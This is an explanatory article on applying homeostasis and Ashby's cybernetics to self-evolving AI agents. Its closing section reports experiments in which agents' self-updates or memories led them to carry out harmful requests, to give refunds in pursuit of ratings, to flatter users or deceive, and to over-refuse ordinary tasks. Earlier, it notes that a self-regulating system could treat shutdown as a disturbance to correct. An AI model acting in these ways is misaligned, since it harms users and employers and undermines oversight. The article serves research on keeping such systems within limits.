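# Homeostasis in self-evolving AI systems: keeping behaviour stable while the system and society change

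## What has to stay stable when a system and its society both change

Homeostasis is the process of keeping certain variables within acceptable limits by correcting deviations, while much else changes. The term comes from physiology, where it describes how a warm-blooded animal keeps its temperature or blood sugar fairly steady through cold, hunger and exertion. Cyberneticians, who studied control in animals and machines, adopted it in the 1940s. The concept is useful in AI safety because some AI systems keep changing after release. A self-evolving system makes lasting changes to its own model, memory, tools or workflow based on its experience in use. Even if its developers tested it carefully before release, a year later it will differ somewhat from the system they tested, and the people around it may have new laws, habits and expectations.

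### Homeostasis in the body

The American physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the term "homeostasis" in 1926. He built on Claude Bernard, who had argued in the nineteenth century that the tissues of higher animals live in the body's own fluids, and that the fairly constant state of those fluids makes the animal independent of the weather. Bechtel and Bich (2024) point out in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* that Cannon chose the Greek prefix for "similar" rather than "same" because the states he had in mind allow some variation.

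Body temperature shows the working parts. Cannon gave 36.3 to 37.3 °C as the normal daily range in humans. If the temperature stays at 42 or 43 °C, proteins in the nerve cells coagulate. In the standard account, nerve cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, are the sensor. They respond to the difference between the brain's temperature and a set point, the target value to which a regulator returns a variable. When the brain is too cold, their signals start shivering, burn brown fat and narrow the blood vessels of the skin. The body warms, the difference shrinks and the signals die down. This is negative feedback: the response opposes the deviation that caused it. The physiologist Hammel wrote it in 1965 as

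R − R₀ = α(T − T_set)

T is the measured temperature and T_set is the set point. R₀ is the body's basal metabolic level, and R is its level under regulation. The factor α gives the strength and direction of the response. For heat production α is negative, so a temperature below the set point raises R above R₀.

Cannon thought more in ranges than in target values. Blood glucose ordinarily varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Below 70, the body releases more of its stored sugar, but serious symptoms appear only at around 45. Cannon called the band between 45 and 70 the margin of safety. Correction starts well before damage does, so it has time to work.

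Physiologists still dispute whether the body contains set points at all. Bechtel and Bich describe critics who find no part of the hypothalamus that compares temperature with a stored reference. These critics prefer the term "balance point" for the value at which many separate processes happen to settle. A language model's rate of refusing dangerous requests usually has no set point either, unlike the temperature a thermostat controls. The rate depends on training, instructions and stored experience, and if one of those shifts, nothing brings it back. A rate that has held steady for months is therefore weak evidence that anything is regulating it.

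### Stable paths and moving set points

An embryo is robust too, but it never goes back to an earlier state. The biologist Conrad Waddington coined "homeorhesis" for the stability of a path rather than a state. He pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. If the ball is pushed up the side of a valley, it rolls back to its course, further down than before.

Matsushita and Kaneko (2019), in *Homeorhesis in Waddington's Landscape by Epigenetic Feedback Regulation*, built a mathematical model with two speeds of change. Genes switch on and off quickly, while chemical marks that make each gene easier or harder to switch on build up slowly in response. When the marks changed very fast, a network locked into whatever pattern it had started with. In about a fifth of randomly wired ten-gene networks, an intermediate speed allowed trajectories from different starting points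 to converge again, which made a robust path possible. A self-evolving system also has fast behaviour and slower updates that shape it, but a safe rate of updating can't be inferred from a model of genes.

Homeorhesis, which keeps a system on a course of change rather than in a fixed state, suits a system that people want to see develop, such as a tutor that follows a child through ten years of school. Its weakness as a model for AI is that somebody has to know the right course beforehand. Evolution shaped the course of an embryo's development over a very long time, but no comparable guide exists for how a society and its AI systems ought to develop together.

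Allostasis, a term that Sterling and Eyer proposed in 1988, means adjusting set points to meet expected demands. *Allostasis* (2012) gives the example of an animal that moves to a warmer place before it cools. On this view, feedback alone is wasteful because it acts only after an error. Set points also change in response to events. A person with a fever shivers and adds blankets because the body's set point is now higher. *How should we teach homeostasis?* (Kuang and Naik, 2026) treats the return to an old set point and the move to a new one as two modes of a single process. The body returns to its old pattern after a small disturbance, but if the disturbance is too large for that pattern to withstand, the body shifts to a new set point and then defends it.

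Anticipation can also go wrong. *Allostasis* attributes chronic high blood pressure to a brain that keeps predicting a need for more pressure. The kidneys, blood vessels and salt appetite all respond to that prediction as they should, and together they hold blood pressure at the wrong level.

### Systems that change themselves

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) sets three conditions for a self-evolving system. Its changes must come from its own experience, they must persist and alter its later behaviour, and it must have some means of exploring or starting to learn without an outside prompt. Most software that changes after release does not meet these conditions, and neither does a chatbot that follows an instruction for only one conversation. The survey describes full autonomy as still an aspiration and includes many partial cases.

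Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide such a system into four parts that can change.

| Part | What it is | Example of a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The parameters of the underlying language model | Training on tasks that the model has generated for itself |
| Memory | Stored experience from earlier tasks | A strategy distilled from past successes and failures |
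| Tools | Programs that the system can call | A new program, written by the system or taken from a public repository |
| Workflow | The order and division of the work | A rearranged sequence of steps that scored better in trials |

They write a single update as

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ stands for the four current parts, and θ′ for the same parts after the update. The trajectory τ is the record of situations and actions in one task. The feedback r comes either from outside, such as a customer's rating, or from the system's own assessment. The function f is the update rule, which turns the trajectory and feedback into a change. After each task, θ′ becomes the new θ, so small effects can accumulate.

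Designers usually choose f to maximize total utility over many tasks, where utility usually means task performance. That sum includes no limit on conduct. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds to good ratings, and which then offers refunds to customers who never asked for one. Each update looks like an improvement by the measure that drives the updates. Their experiments found that changes to any of the four parts could reduce safety.

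Products with some of these features are already on the market. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended its personal agents, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and learn what matters to their user, which requires at least a lasting memory. The agents launched in September for Pro subscribers only. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use the agents.

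AI also does a growing share of the work of making AI. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's model Claude now writes over 90% of the company's code. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. One model's work helps to shape the next, though less directly than when an agent rewrites its own memory overnight, because Anthropic's staff can still examine each new model before release.

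### The problem in symbols

The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby used the term "essential variable" for a quantity that must stay within limits for a system to count as working acceptably. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson, 2013) describes the zone between the lower and upper bounds of these variables. Let the viable region, Ω(t), be this zone at time t, the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits. If x(t) is the system's behaviour at time t, then x(t) must stay within Ω(t) as both change.

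x(t) ∈ Ω(t) at every time t

The difficulty is that everything in this line changes over time. Here s(t) is the state of society, meaning its members, norms and laws, and e(t) represents outside events.

- The system changes: θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), τ(t), r(t)), and x(t) depends on θ(t).
- Society moves the limits: Ω(t) depends on s(t).
- The system's behaviour affects society: s(t+1) = h(s(t), x(t), e(t)), where h is whatever process carries a society from one state to the next.

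The feedback r(t) comes largely from the same society, which closes the loop.

Suppose the members of a family ask their household assistant 100 questions a month about one another, such as where Maya is or whether her father has paid the school. Let x be the number of questions it answers with personal detail. The family would find the assistant useless if x were below 20 and intrusive if x were above 40, so Ω runs from 20 to 40. The assistant starts at x = 30.

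The parents tend to thank the system for detailed answers. Its memory fills up with cases in which they liked the detail, and within six months x has risen to 45. The behaviour has left the viable region because the system changed, while the family's views on privacy stayed the same.

Suppose instead that the developers had frozen the memory on the first day, so that x stays at 30. Maya turns sixteen, and her grandfather, who has medical appointments, moves in. The family agrees that whereabouts and health are each person's own business, so Ω moves to between 10 and 25. The assistant's x of 30 is now outside the limits, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

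The third source of change is performative feedback, in which a deployed system changes the people or data it later learns from. Because the assistant always answers, people in the house stop asking each other and get used to the arrangement. A year later, they would accept anything up to 50, so an assistant at 45 is back inside the region. This change is harder to judge because the family may have discovered that it likes openness, or Maya may have given up objecting, and a survey of current approval would give the same result in both cases.

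It must also be possible to stay inside Ω, not just to be there today. In viability theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with control under constraints, the safer set is called the viability kernel, which *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) defines as the starting states from which at least one course stays within the constraints forever. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) examines a lake beside farmland, with constraints that protect both the water and the farmers' livelihood. From some states that still satisfy every constraint, even the most severe control cannot stop the lake from becoming overloaded with nutrients or the farming from becoming unsustainable.

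An assistant at 39, with a memory full of rewarded disclosures and a family that reviews it once a year, may be in that position. But the lake calculation relies on known equations and fixed constraints. For a self-evolving system among people, the constraints change and nobody has the equation for h, so for now developers can use the kernel to think about the danger but cannot compute it.

### Staying in operation and behaving acceptably

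Homeostasis in a machine can mean that it keeps itself running by holding its battery charge, memory load or error rate within range. The word can also mean that the machine keeps its behaviour within limits that matter to others.

In living things, the limits come from the need to survive. *The Problem of Meaning* describes an organism's basic norm as the distinction between what helps and what threatens its continued existence. For example, a bacterium moves toward what it can metabolise and away from what inhibits its metabolism. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* discusses similar limits in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, where researchers have derived the conditions under which a pattern persists. A household assistant's survival has no such link to how it behaves. If it discloses too much information, its servers run as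 well as before, and its ratings may even go up. People have to set the limit, build a sensor for it and connect the sensor to something that corrects the behaviour.

So a system can keep itself running without behaving acceptably, or the reverse. The refund agent scores well on its own health measures while it gives away its employer's money. An assistant that lets the family switch it off for good has behaved acceptably and stopped running. The two aims can also conflict, because a regulator that has its own continued operation as an essential variable would register a shutdown as a disturbance to correct. In ordinary cases they overlap, since an assistant that crashes also fails to remind the grandfather to take his medicine.

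A system may have to change its conduct to keep it acceptable. *Homeostasis and Health* (Bich and Menatti, 2025) argues that organisms usually cope with disturbances by changing themselves and seldom return to an initial state. At high altitude, for example, breathing and heart rate increase, and holding either at its sea-level value would do harm. Freezing an AI system gives some protection against bad updates but none against changes in society's norms, and it preserves any faults the system started with.

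If targets may move, someone could defend any drift as adaptation and say that 45 is simply the assistant's new set point. In physiology, Bich and Menatti cite a similar complaint by Speakman and colleagues that a set point for body weight which shifts with social class, marital status or television habits is not really set. In an animal, survival is at least a rough test of whether a new level was an adaptation or an illness. An assistant's own workings contain no such test, so the distinction has to depend on whether the family chose 45 knowing that it could have had 25, or the assistant's updates reached 45 first and the family got used to it.

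## Ashby's two-level regulator and its use in AI agents

In March 1948 Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine that kept four variables within limits by changing its own wiring. One process produced its behaviour from moment to moment, and a slower one changed how it behaved. Self-evolving AI systems are far more complicated, but these are also the two processes that matter in them.

### The homeostat

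Ashby's homeostat, which stood at Barnwood House Hospital in Gloucester, had four units made from Royal Air Force bomb-control equipment. Each unit carried a pivoted magnet that could swing either way from a central position. The angles of the four magnets were the variables to keep within limits. A wire on each magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage in the wire depended on how far the magnet had swung. The unit turned this voltage into a current and sent it to coils in the other three units. The coils pulled on those units' magnets, so each magnet responded to the positions of all the others.

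Each connection had two settings, the direction in which the incoming current pulled and the share of the current that got through. Ashby could set these by hand or have a stepping switch with 25 positions set some of them. He took the values for the positions from a published table of random numbers. With one switch in each of its four units, the machine had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible arrangements.

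After a disturbance, events ran in this order:

1. One magnet moves, which changes the currents to the other three. They move as well, and their currents act back on the first.
2. If the current settings suit the situation, these movements oppose the disturbance and all four magnets return to the centre.
3. If the settings do not suit it, the movements reinforce each other and the magnets swing further out.
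4. When a magnet reaches about 45 degrees, a relay closes in its unit and the stepping switch moves to its next position, which gives the unit new random settings.
5. The switch goes on moving every two or three seconds for as long as the magnet stays out.
6. When the magnets come back inside the limit, the switches stop, and the machine keeps whatever settings it has reached.

The homeostat had no memory of failed settings and could not measure how close a failed setting had come to working. It still recovered from changes that an ordinary regulator could not correct. In one trial with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the unit pushed its magnet away from the centre. The magnet swung past the limit, the switch moved to a new setting, and that setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed and the fourth worked. In a trial with two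 units, he reversed the first unit's connection to the second, and the machine settled only after it had reversed the second unit's connection to the first.

In another trial, Ashby tested a complication he had thought of only after building the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, searched for new settings, and found some that worked. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings depended on the fibre. This kind of search adapts to every condition present at the time, including ones nobody has listed. If an AI agent settles into acceptable behaviour during a trial, that behaviour may likewise depend on something specific to the trial, such as unusually patient users.

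### A fast loop and a slow loop

Ashby's name for this property was ultrastability. An ultrastable system has a fast loop that corrects deviations and a slow loop that changes the corrector when correction fails. If x(t) is the system's behaviour, θ its current settings and e(t) outside events, the two loops are:

- Fast: x(t+1) = g(x(t), θ, e(t)), where g describes how the system responds under its present settings.
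- Slow: θ stays the same while x(t) is inside a trigger limit, and takes a new random value when x(t) crosses it.

Ashby compared this with an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects an ordinary automatic pilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it makes every small roll larger and never corrects itself. An ultrastable pilot would also increase the roll at first, but the growing roll would trigger new settings until one of them levelled the plane.

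The trigger has to lie inside the viable region, so that the slow loop starts before an essential variable reaches a dangerous value. Cannon's margin of safety for blood sugar serves the same purpose. The slow loop must also give the fast loop time to settle, which is why Ashby noted in 1941 that a higher level must usually change more slowly than a lower one. If the stepping switch moved ten times a second, it would move off good settings before the magnets had swung back.

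The update rules that Shao and colleagues describe change a system after every task, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Adaptive controllers in engineering also adjust themselves all the time, and they can drift in response to small measurement errors. Ashby's slow loop does nothing while the variables stay within their limits, so small changes do not accumulate. But the loop works only if its trigger detects the problem. The customer-service agent that gives away refunds, for example, would never set off a relay that monitored customer ratings.

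### How many responses a regulator needs

The slow loop can only choose among the settings that the machine has. Ashby's law of requisite variety puts a figure on this restriction. Variety is the number of states that an observer can distinguish, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. Measured in bits, the law is:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Suppose a room may be anywhere from 0 to 15 whole degrees too cold, giving 16 possible disturbances. A heater has four settings, which warm the room by 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees. With the best setting each time, the room ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too cold. Sixteen disturbances divided by four responses leave four outcomes. Measured in bits, that is 4 for the disturbances minus 2 for the responses, which leaves 2 for the outcomes. Getting the temperature exactly right every time would take 16 settings,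 but four are enough if the people in the room don't mind it being up to three degrees too cold. A regulator therefore needs fewer responses when the viable region is wider.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply the law to agents built on language models. They split the agent's variety into two parts and require that

min(V(O), V(I)) ≥ V(W)

V(O) is the variety of what the agent can do, V(I) is the variety of situations it can tell apart internally, and V(W) is the variety of its surroundings. The smaller of V(O) and V(I) limits how much of V(W) the agent can handle. A household assistant that can only answer in full or refuse has too few responses, however well it understands the family. Even an assistant with twenty ways of answering has too little internal variety if it cannot tell whether Maya or her grandfather is asking. The assistant also needs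 more variety when society changes. Once the family decides that health and whereabouts are private to each person, it has to make distinctions that did not matter before.

The formula is too strict as a general requirement. Ashby's law applies where different disturbances would lead to different outcomes if the response stayed the same. In practice, many situations call for the same response, and people accept a range of outcomes. The law also states a necessary but not sufficient condition. An agent with a thousand tools may still pick the wrong one, and each added tool gives it another way to do harm.

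A second result from cybernetics proves less than its reputation suggests. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published the good regulator theorem, whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. In the theorem, a regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible. The theorem shows that the simplest such regulator always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. If S is the state and R is the regulator's action, then R = m(S) for some fixed rule m.

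Here, "model" means only that rule, which may treat many different states alike. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 °C and off above it follows such a rule, though nothing inside it represents the walls or tomorrow's weather. The theorem does not show that a regulator must be able to predict anything, nor does it explain how a system could become a good regulator. An outcome can also be predictable but unacceptable. For example, a family may hate a household assistant that gives away personal details exactly 45 times a month. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that an agent that behaves steadily must understand the people it serves.

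### A thousand parts

Random search worked with four magnets. Ashby calculated what would happen with 1,000 variables (N in the table) if each had a ½ chance (p) of becoming stable in any given second.

| How the parts become stable | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/pᴺ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each staying stable once it has settled | N/p | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
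| In parallel, each independently of the rest | Of the order of 1/p | A few seconds, with about 11 for the slowest part |

Ashby's published figures for the second and third cases, about 8 minutes and half a second, are a quarter of the correct values because he multiplied by one half where his formulas divide by it. The error doesn't affect his point. A system whose parts all depend on each other has to get everything right at once, which will never happen by chance, but if it can keep what already works while it changes the rest, the same task takes minutes.

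When the homeostat adapted to a second set of conditions, it normally lost its adaptation to the first. If the two sets alternated, it could find one arrangement that suited both, but this soon becomes hopeless as the number of sets grows. Suppose that a machine tries ten arrangements a second, and that each has a one in ten chance of suiting any given set of conditions. The machine would need a second on average to find an arrangement that suited one set, but more than three billion centuries to find a single arrangement that suited 20. If it could find and keep a separate arrangement for each set, it would need about 20 seconds.

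Modern AI training calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the result, so it can adjust billions of parameters together. Ashby's estimate of centuries applies to blind search and does not predict how long this training takes. Modular change matters now mainly because it limits the damage that one update can do. A language model uses the same parameters for many kinds of behaviour, so training it to be more discreet about health may also change how it writes letters. If the rule about health is in a separate memory file, the developers can change that file, observe the effect and restore the old version if needed.

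Separating the parts also has a drawback. Ashby pointed out that adaptation needs connection as well as independence, because some problems involve several parts at once. For example, one module of the household assistant might handle whereabouts and another health. When Maya asks why her grandfather is out on Tuesday afternoon, each module may follow its own rule correctly, but the answer, that he is at the heart clinic, falls under both rules.

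### Software that redesigns itself

Engineers already build something like Ashby's fast loop into self-adaptive software, which monitors its own operation and changes its configuration to keep meeting its goals. Weyns, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems*, argue that such software can handle only the changes its designers anticipated. In their example, the software for a city's transport system runs more vehicles and adjusts fares when cameras detect more passengers on a route. It can do this because its designers foresaw that demand would vary and built in a response.

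Dirt on the camera lenses is a different kind of problem if nobody planned for it. Today, human developers would write and install new software. Weyns and colleagues propose a second level that would do most of this work automatically, and they call the result a self-evolving computing system. Their term is narrower than the general idea of a system that learns from use, since it refers to changes in the software's architecture that take it beyond the conditions it was built for. The proposed second level has these parts:

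- A self-representation: up-to-date models of the software, its goals and its surroundings.
- A detector for unanticipated change, which covers both anomalies and new goals.
- An evolutionary engine, which produces variants of the design and selects among them.
- A sandbox, a separate environment in which the engine tries out the variants.
- Warehouses of new components. Each component comes with a description of what it does and instructions that a machine can follow to install it.

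When the lenses are dirty, the detector registers a drop in image quality. The engine searches a warehouse and finds a component that removes noise from images. It adds the component to its model of the system, runs variants in the sandbox, and scores them by image resolution and quality. When a variant meets the system's goals, it replaces the design in use.

This improves on the homeostat because the engine looks for components that fit the problem instead of drawing settings at random, and because failures happen in the sandbox rather than on the streets. People still do much of the work. In the example, someone has to write the noise-removal component and put it in the warehouse. In a second example, where the new goal is to reduce pollution, an operator enters the goal and a field worker may have to switch on the sensors. The choice of score also matters, because a component could score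 well on image quality while erasing a cyclist at the edge of the picture.

Weyns and colleagues describe their paper as a vision and present no working system. They list basic unsolved problems, including how to detect anomalies in complex data and how to describe components so that a machine can combine them safely. Since 2022, language-model agents that write and install their own tools have made parts of the plan easier to build, but they do not provide its central safeguard, which is a representation of the system itself accurate enough to show what a change will affect.

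### Holding a goal and revising it

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Agent Cybernetics, a framework for language-model agents. One of its six principles is a two-level design for keeping an agent on task, intended to address goal drift during long jobs. As the agent works, its context (the text the model can take into account at one time) fills up with error messages, half-finished plans and tool results. The original instruction becomes a smaller and smaller part of the context, and the agent starts doing whatever makes the latest step succeed.

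The inner loop keeps the goal fixed. For a coding agent, Wang and colleagues recommend putting a structured summary back into the context every 20 to 50 steps. The summary contains the original specification, finished and unfinished items, and the requirements the program currently violates. If the number of violated requirements has not decreased after several consecutive summaries, the outer loop takes over and may rewrite the goal, divide it into new parts or ask a person.

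A research agent needs the outer loop more because it gets little quick feedback. Wang and colleagues imagine one that starts with the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and drifts, one sensible step at a time, into comparing prompts. Their inner loop would flag any search that had too little in common with the original question. The outer loop would then have to determine whether the evidence showed that the question was a bad one, or whether the agent had drifted from it and was now rewriting it to match. They ask for evidence-based justification and explicit confirmation before the agent adopts a new question.

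Agent Cybernetics presents this design as an application of Ashby's ultrastability, but its outer loop can change the viable region itself. The homeostat's slow loop changed the connections and left the 45-degree limit fixed. If the household assistant keeps giving away personal details 45 times a month when the family's limit is 40, an outer loop of Ashby's kind would change the assistant's memory or its rules for using it until the number fell. An outer loop that can revise the region could more easily raise the limit to 50. Both systems would then report that they were within limits, although the second assistant would still be giving away details 45 times a month.

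Sometimes a limit is wrong, and an agent that cannot question it will keep failing. However, the agent cannot tell from repeated failure alone whether the goal or its own behaviour is at fault. Asking a person is therefore the safest of the three options, but the framework does not give it priority. A control loop also cannot determine who has the authority to revise the limits.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* is a position paper and reports no experiments. Nobody has yet shown that its two loops work better than simple reminders of the task, or that an agent can reliably tell a justified change of goal from drift. Most of its thresholds are symbols without values. Wang and colleagues say that current agents have at most the inner loop and that the outer one "remains largely unimplemented". Their recommendations are specific enough to test. A coding agent could work on the same long tasks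 with no reminders, with the inner loop alone, and with both loops, while independent reviewers judged whether each change of goal was justified.

### A simulation with movable set points

There is some experimental evidence on whether it helps to let set points move, though it comes from simulated animals. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, placed six agents in a small world with food. Each agent had two needs, energy and social contact, and died if its energy ran out. Khan compared three kinds of regulation:

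- Homeostatic agents had fixed set points, 0.7 for energy and 0.8 for social contact, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Allostatic agents could also move their energy set point. A stress signal modelled on the hormone cortisol rose when their needs went unmet and resources were scarce, and the set point fell as the signal rose. Once the signal levelled off, the set point drifted back towards 0.7.
- Social allostatic agents had a second signal as well, modelled on oxytocin, which rose after friendly contact. It made them slower to become stressed and less sensitive to differences in rank.

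The rule for the energy set point I was

dI/dt = −2 · dC/dt + 0.001 · (0.7 − I)

where C is the stress signal. Khan also kept I between 0.5 and 1.0. The agents lived in three kinds of world. One always had four food items. In another, the number went gradually from four down to one and back, and in the harshest it jumped between four and one every 2,000 steps. Khan ran each of the nine combinations 24 times, for 30,000 steps a run.

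Allostatic agents lived about 13% longer than homeostatic ones on average, though this figure is uncertain, with an interval from 0.3% to 26%. Social allostatic agents lived about 29% longer than homeostatic ones. The advantage grew as the food supply became less stable. Movable set points alone cannot explain the 29% gain, because the social agents also treated each other differently.

Khan's second measure was how far the agents' needs were from their set points. Social allostatic agents did better on it than homeostatic ones, while plain allostatic agents showed no statistically significant advantage. The measure is a flawed way to compare them because an agent can reduce the distance by moving its set point. Length of life avoids this problem because an agent with no energy is dead whatever its set point was. The average threshold for becoming stressed in the harshest world, reported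 as 0.45, also needs checking because Khan's formula does not allow it to fall below 0.5.

The simulation supports a limited kind of flexibility. Khan chose the range within which the set point could move, the value it returned to and the rule that moved it, and the agents could not change any of these. The simulation also attached no penalty to adapting, which Khan calls a critical limitation because constant adjustment causes wear in real bodies. For AI systems, the result is a reason to test targets that move within fixed bounds, but it does not support letting a system choose those bounds.

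### The price of a trial and the source of the limits

The homeostat could search at random because a bad setting did no harm. A magnet swung too far, and two or three seconds later the machine switched to another setting. Ashby wrote that one could safely connect an ultrastable pilot to an aeroplane's wing flaps at random, but that is true only if the pilot finds a good setting before the plane crashes. A system that learns only from failure cannot cope with a failure that ends its search, and Ashby recognized this problem. If some position of the magnets had released a powerful spring that dragged them away permanently, the homeostat would have done nothing to avoid that position.

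Many actions of AI agents are of this kind. An agent can't unsend an email or take back a diagnosis it has revealed to a family. Wang and colleagues suggest sorting an agent's computer commands into those that only read information, those whose effects the agent can reverse, and those that destroy something. A person would have to approve any command of the last kind, however confident the agent was. This rule works better for commands that delete files than for conversation, where a sentence that looks harmless may do the damage.

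Trials among people are also slow. A family may need six months to learn whether it can live with a new level of openness. If one arrangement in ten is acceptable, a random search with two trials a year would take five years on average, and Maya would have grown up by then. Trials in a sandbox are faster, but simulated families may differ from the real one in ways that matter, as the homeostat with the glass fibre differed from the one without it.

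Even a search that uses few resources and can be undone needs a criterion for failure. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit and built the relay that responded to it. He also described a seven-year-old girl who was born unable to feel pain. She leaned against a hot stove without concern, and her mother noticed only when the mother smelled burning. The girl could learn and move away, but she lacked the signal that should have made her do so. People have to supply both the limit and the signal for an AI agent. A third loop that chose the limits would not remove that need, because it would also need a standard for choosing them.

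## How self-made updates degrade behaviour: the experiments

An agent that learns from its own successes keeps what helped it finish a task, but gathers little experience of when it should have stopped. Since September 2025, several research groups have tested how this affects agents' behaviour. They usually let an agent improve itself on ordinary work, such as fixing software or doing chores in a simulated house, and then give it new harmful requests. They compare its answers with those from before the updates. Most of the agents got better at their work but also became more likely to carry out a harmful request.

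### Training on self-made tasks

Shao and colleagues, who call the problem "misevolution", tested changes to all four parts of a self-evolving system: its model, memory, tools and workflow. To test changes to the model, they used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a language model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. A computer runs the code to check each answer. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved from 54.0% to 72.6% on a set of mathematics problems, but its rate of safe responses to HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. Its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious programs, fell from 31.3% to 0.6%.

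Harmful training data cannot explain this, because Shao and colleagues found only coding exercises in the problems and solutions. They also trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, without Absolute-Zero's trial and error, and its safe responses fell further, to 52.25%. They suspect that refusal is a shallow habit that developers add late in training and that later training for any other purpose can wear away. That explanation fits several of their models poorly, because they were base models, which had not been through the late stage of training that normally teaches refusal.

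SEAgent is another self-training method, for agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. It sets the agent harder exercises as its skills improve. Before training, the agent refused to put a frightening picture into a video to scare viewers, but after training it did. Across 140 risky situations, it completed the unsafe action 55.3% of the time after training, up from 39.5%. The rise may partly reflect greater skill rather than less caution, because a more capable agent finishes more tasks of every kind. But the agent also set out to do something unsafe more often in most categories, as judged by GPT-4o.

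### Memories of success

An agent's behaviour can also degrade while its model stays fixed. Shao and colleagues ran the coding agent SE-Agent on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B model. Over three rounds of work on 50 real software problems, the agent wrote notes on the strategies that had succeeded, and the share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave the model RedCode-Gen's requests for malicious programs, with the notes in its context. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of responses received intermediate grades, which cover irrelevant or incomplete code.

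Besides containing the notes, the later prompt was longer and told the model to use the strategies to help complete the current task. Either the added length or the instruction might have weakened the model's refusals by itself.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on two sets of harmful web tasks and one of dangerous household instructions, before and after the agents had built up memories of harmless tasks. The rate of harmful actions rose in all 21 combinations of model and task set. On a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, memories prepared in advance raised GPT-4o's rate from 37% to 50% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%. When the memory grew during use, GPT-4o reached 51%. To test whether the added length caused the rise, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the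 same length. GPT-4o then scored 38%, almost the same as with no memory.

The memories look harmless. Examples include advice to focus on the main goal and avoid distractions, and to locate an object before using it. Annotators examined the cases in which adding such memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on the browser tasks, they attributed half of these cases to general procedures for completing tasks. Another 45% involved actions that are usually safe but were dangerous in that context.

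In the other 5%, the memory had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed. That share was much larger elsewhere, reaching 39% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the household tasks. In these cases, the agent's earlier failure to produce a valid plan had looked like caution, so some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence.

Agents in real use will also receive harmful requests, so their memory may include refusals. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience. Later behaviour got worse when the agents' memories showed them carrying out these tasks. Memories of refusing the tasks largely prevented the rise in harmful actions, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this more directly by placing past refusals in the context before giving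 the model ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of the ordinary tasks with no refusals in its history, and 14.8% after 20 refusals. The effect varies a good deal between models; Qwen3-30B-A3B refused only 0.8% after the same history.

Memory therefore pushes an agent's behaviour towards whatever the memory contains, and can push it out of the viable region on either side. For example, a household assistant with a long record of refusals could end up refusing so many of the family's questions that it became useless.

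Ratings can also lead agents to repeat past actions in cases where they do harm. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history listed past actions and their satisfaction scores, and the highest-rated actions were bad choices for the case the agent then faced. One customer service agent issued a refund when asked "What is your exchange policy?" In one run, Gemini-2.5-Pro behaved unsafely in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. Without the histories, no model behaved unsafely in any case.

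High stakes gave some protection. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the ratings in all ten customer-service cases but in none of the ten finance cases, where it refused, for example, to advise a user on stealing from a grandmother's retirement account. Because researchers wrote the histories, the results show how easily a skewed memory misleads a model, but not how often an agent would acquire one.

Retained experience can also affect honesty. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which agents that stored users' claims were more likely to flatter those users in later sessions. In another, agents that revised their strategies for a bidding game came to favour deception, which carried over to other settings.

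### Tools and workflows

A tool that an agent writes for one task can be adequate for that task but unsafe for the next. Shao and colleagues tested this by giving agents pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a small program to unpack an ordinary archive, then receive an archive containing a file path crafted to overwrite a system file. Across eight models and 25 pairs, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, with GPT-4o the worst at 76%. The tool itself was faulty in about half of the unsafe cases, and in the rest the agent left out a check when using a sound tool.

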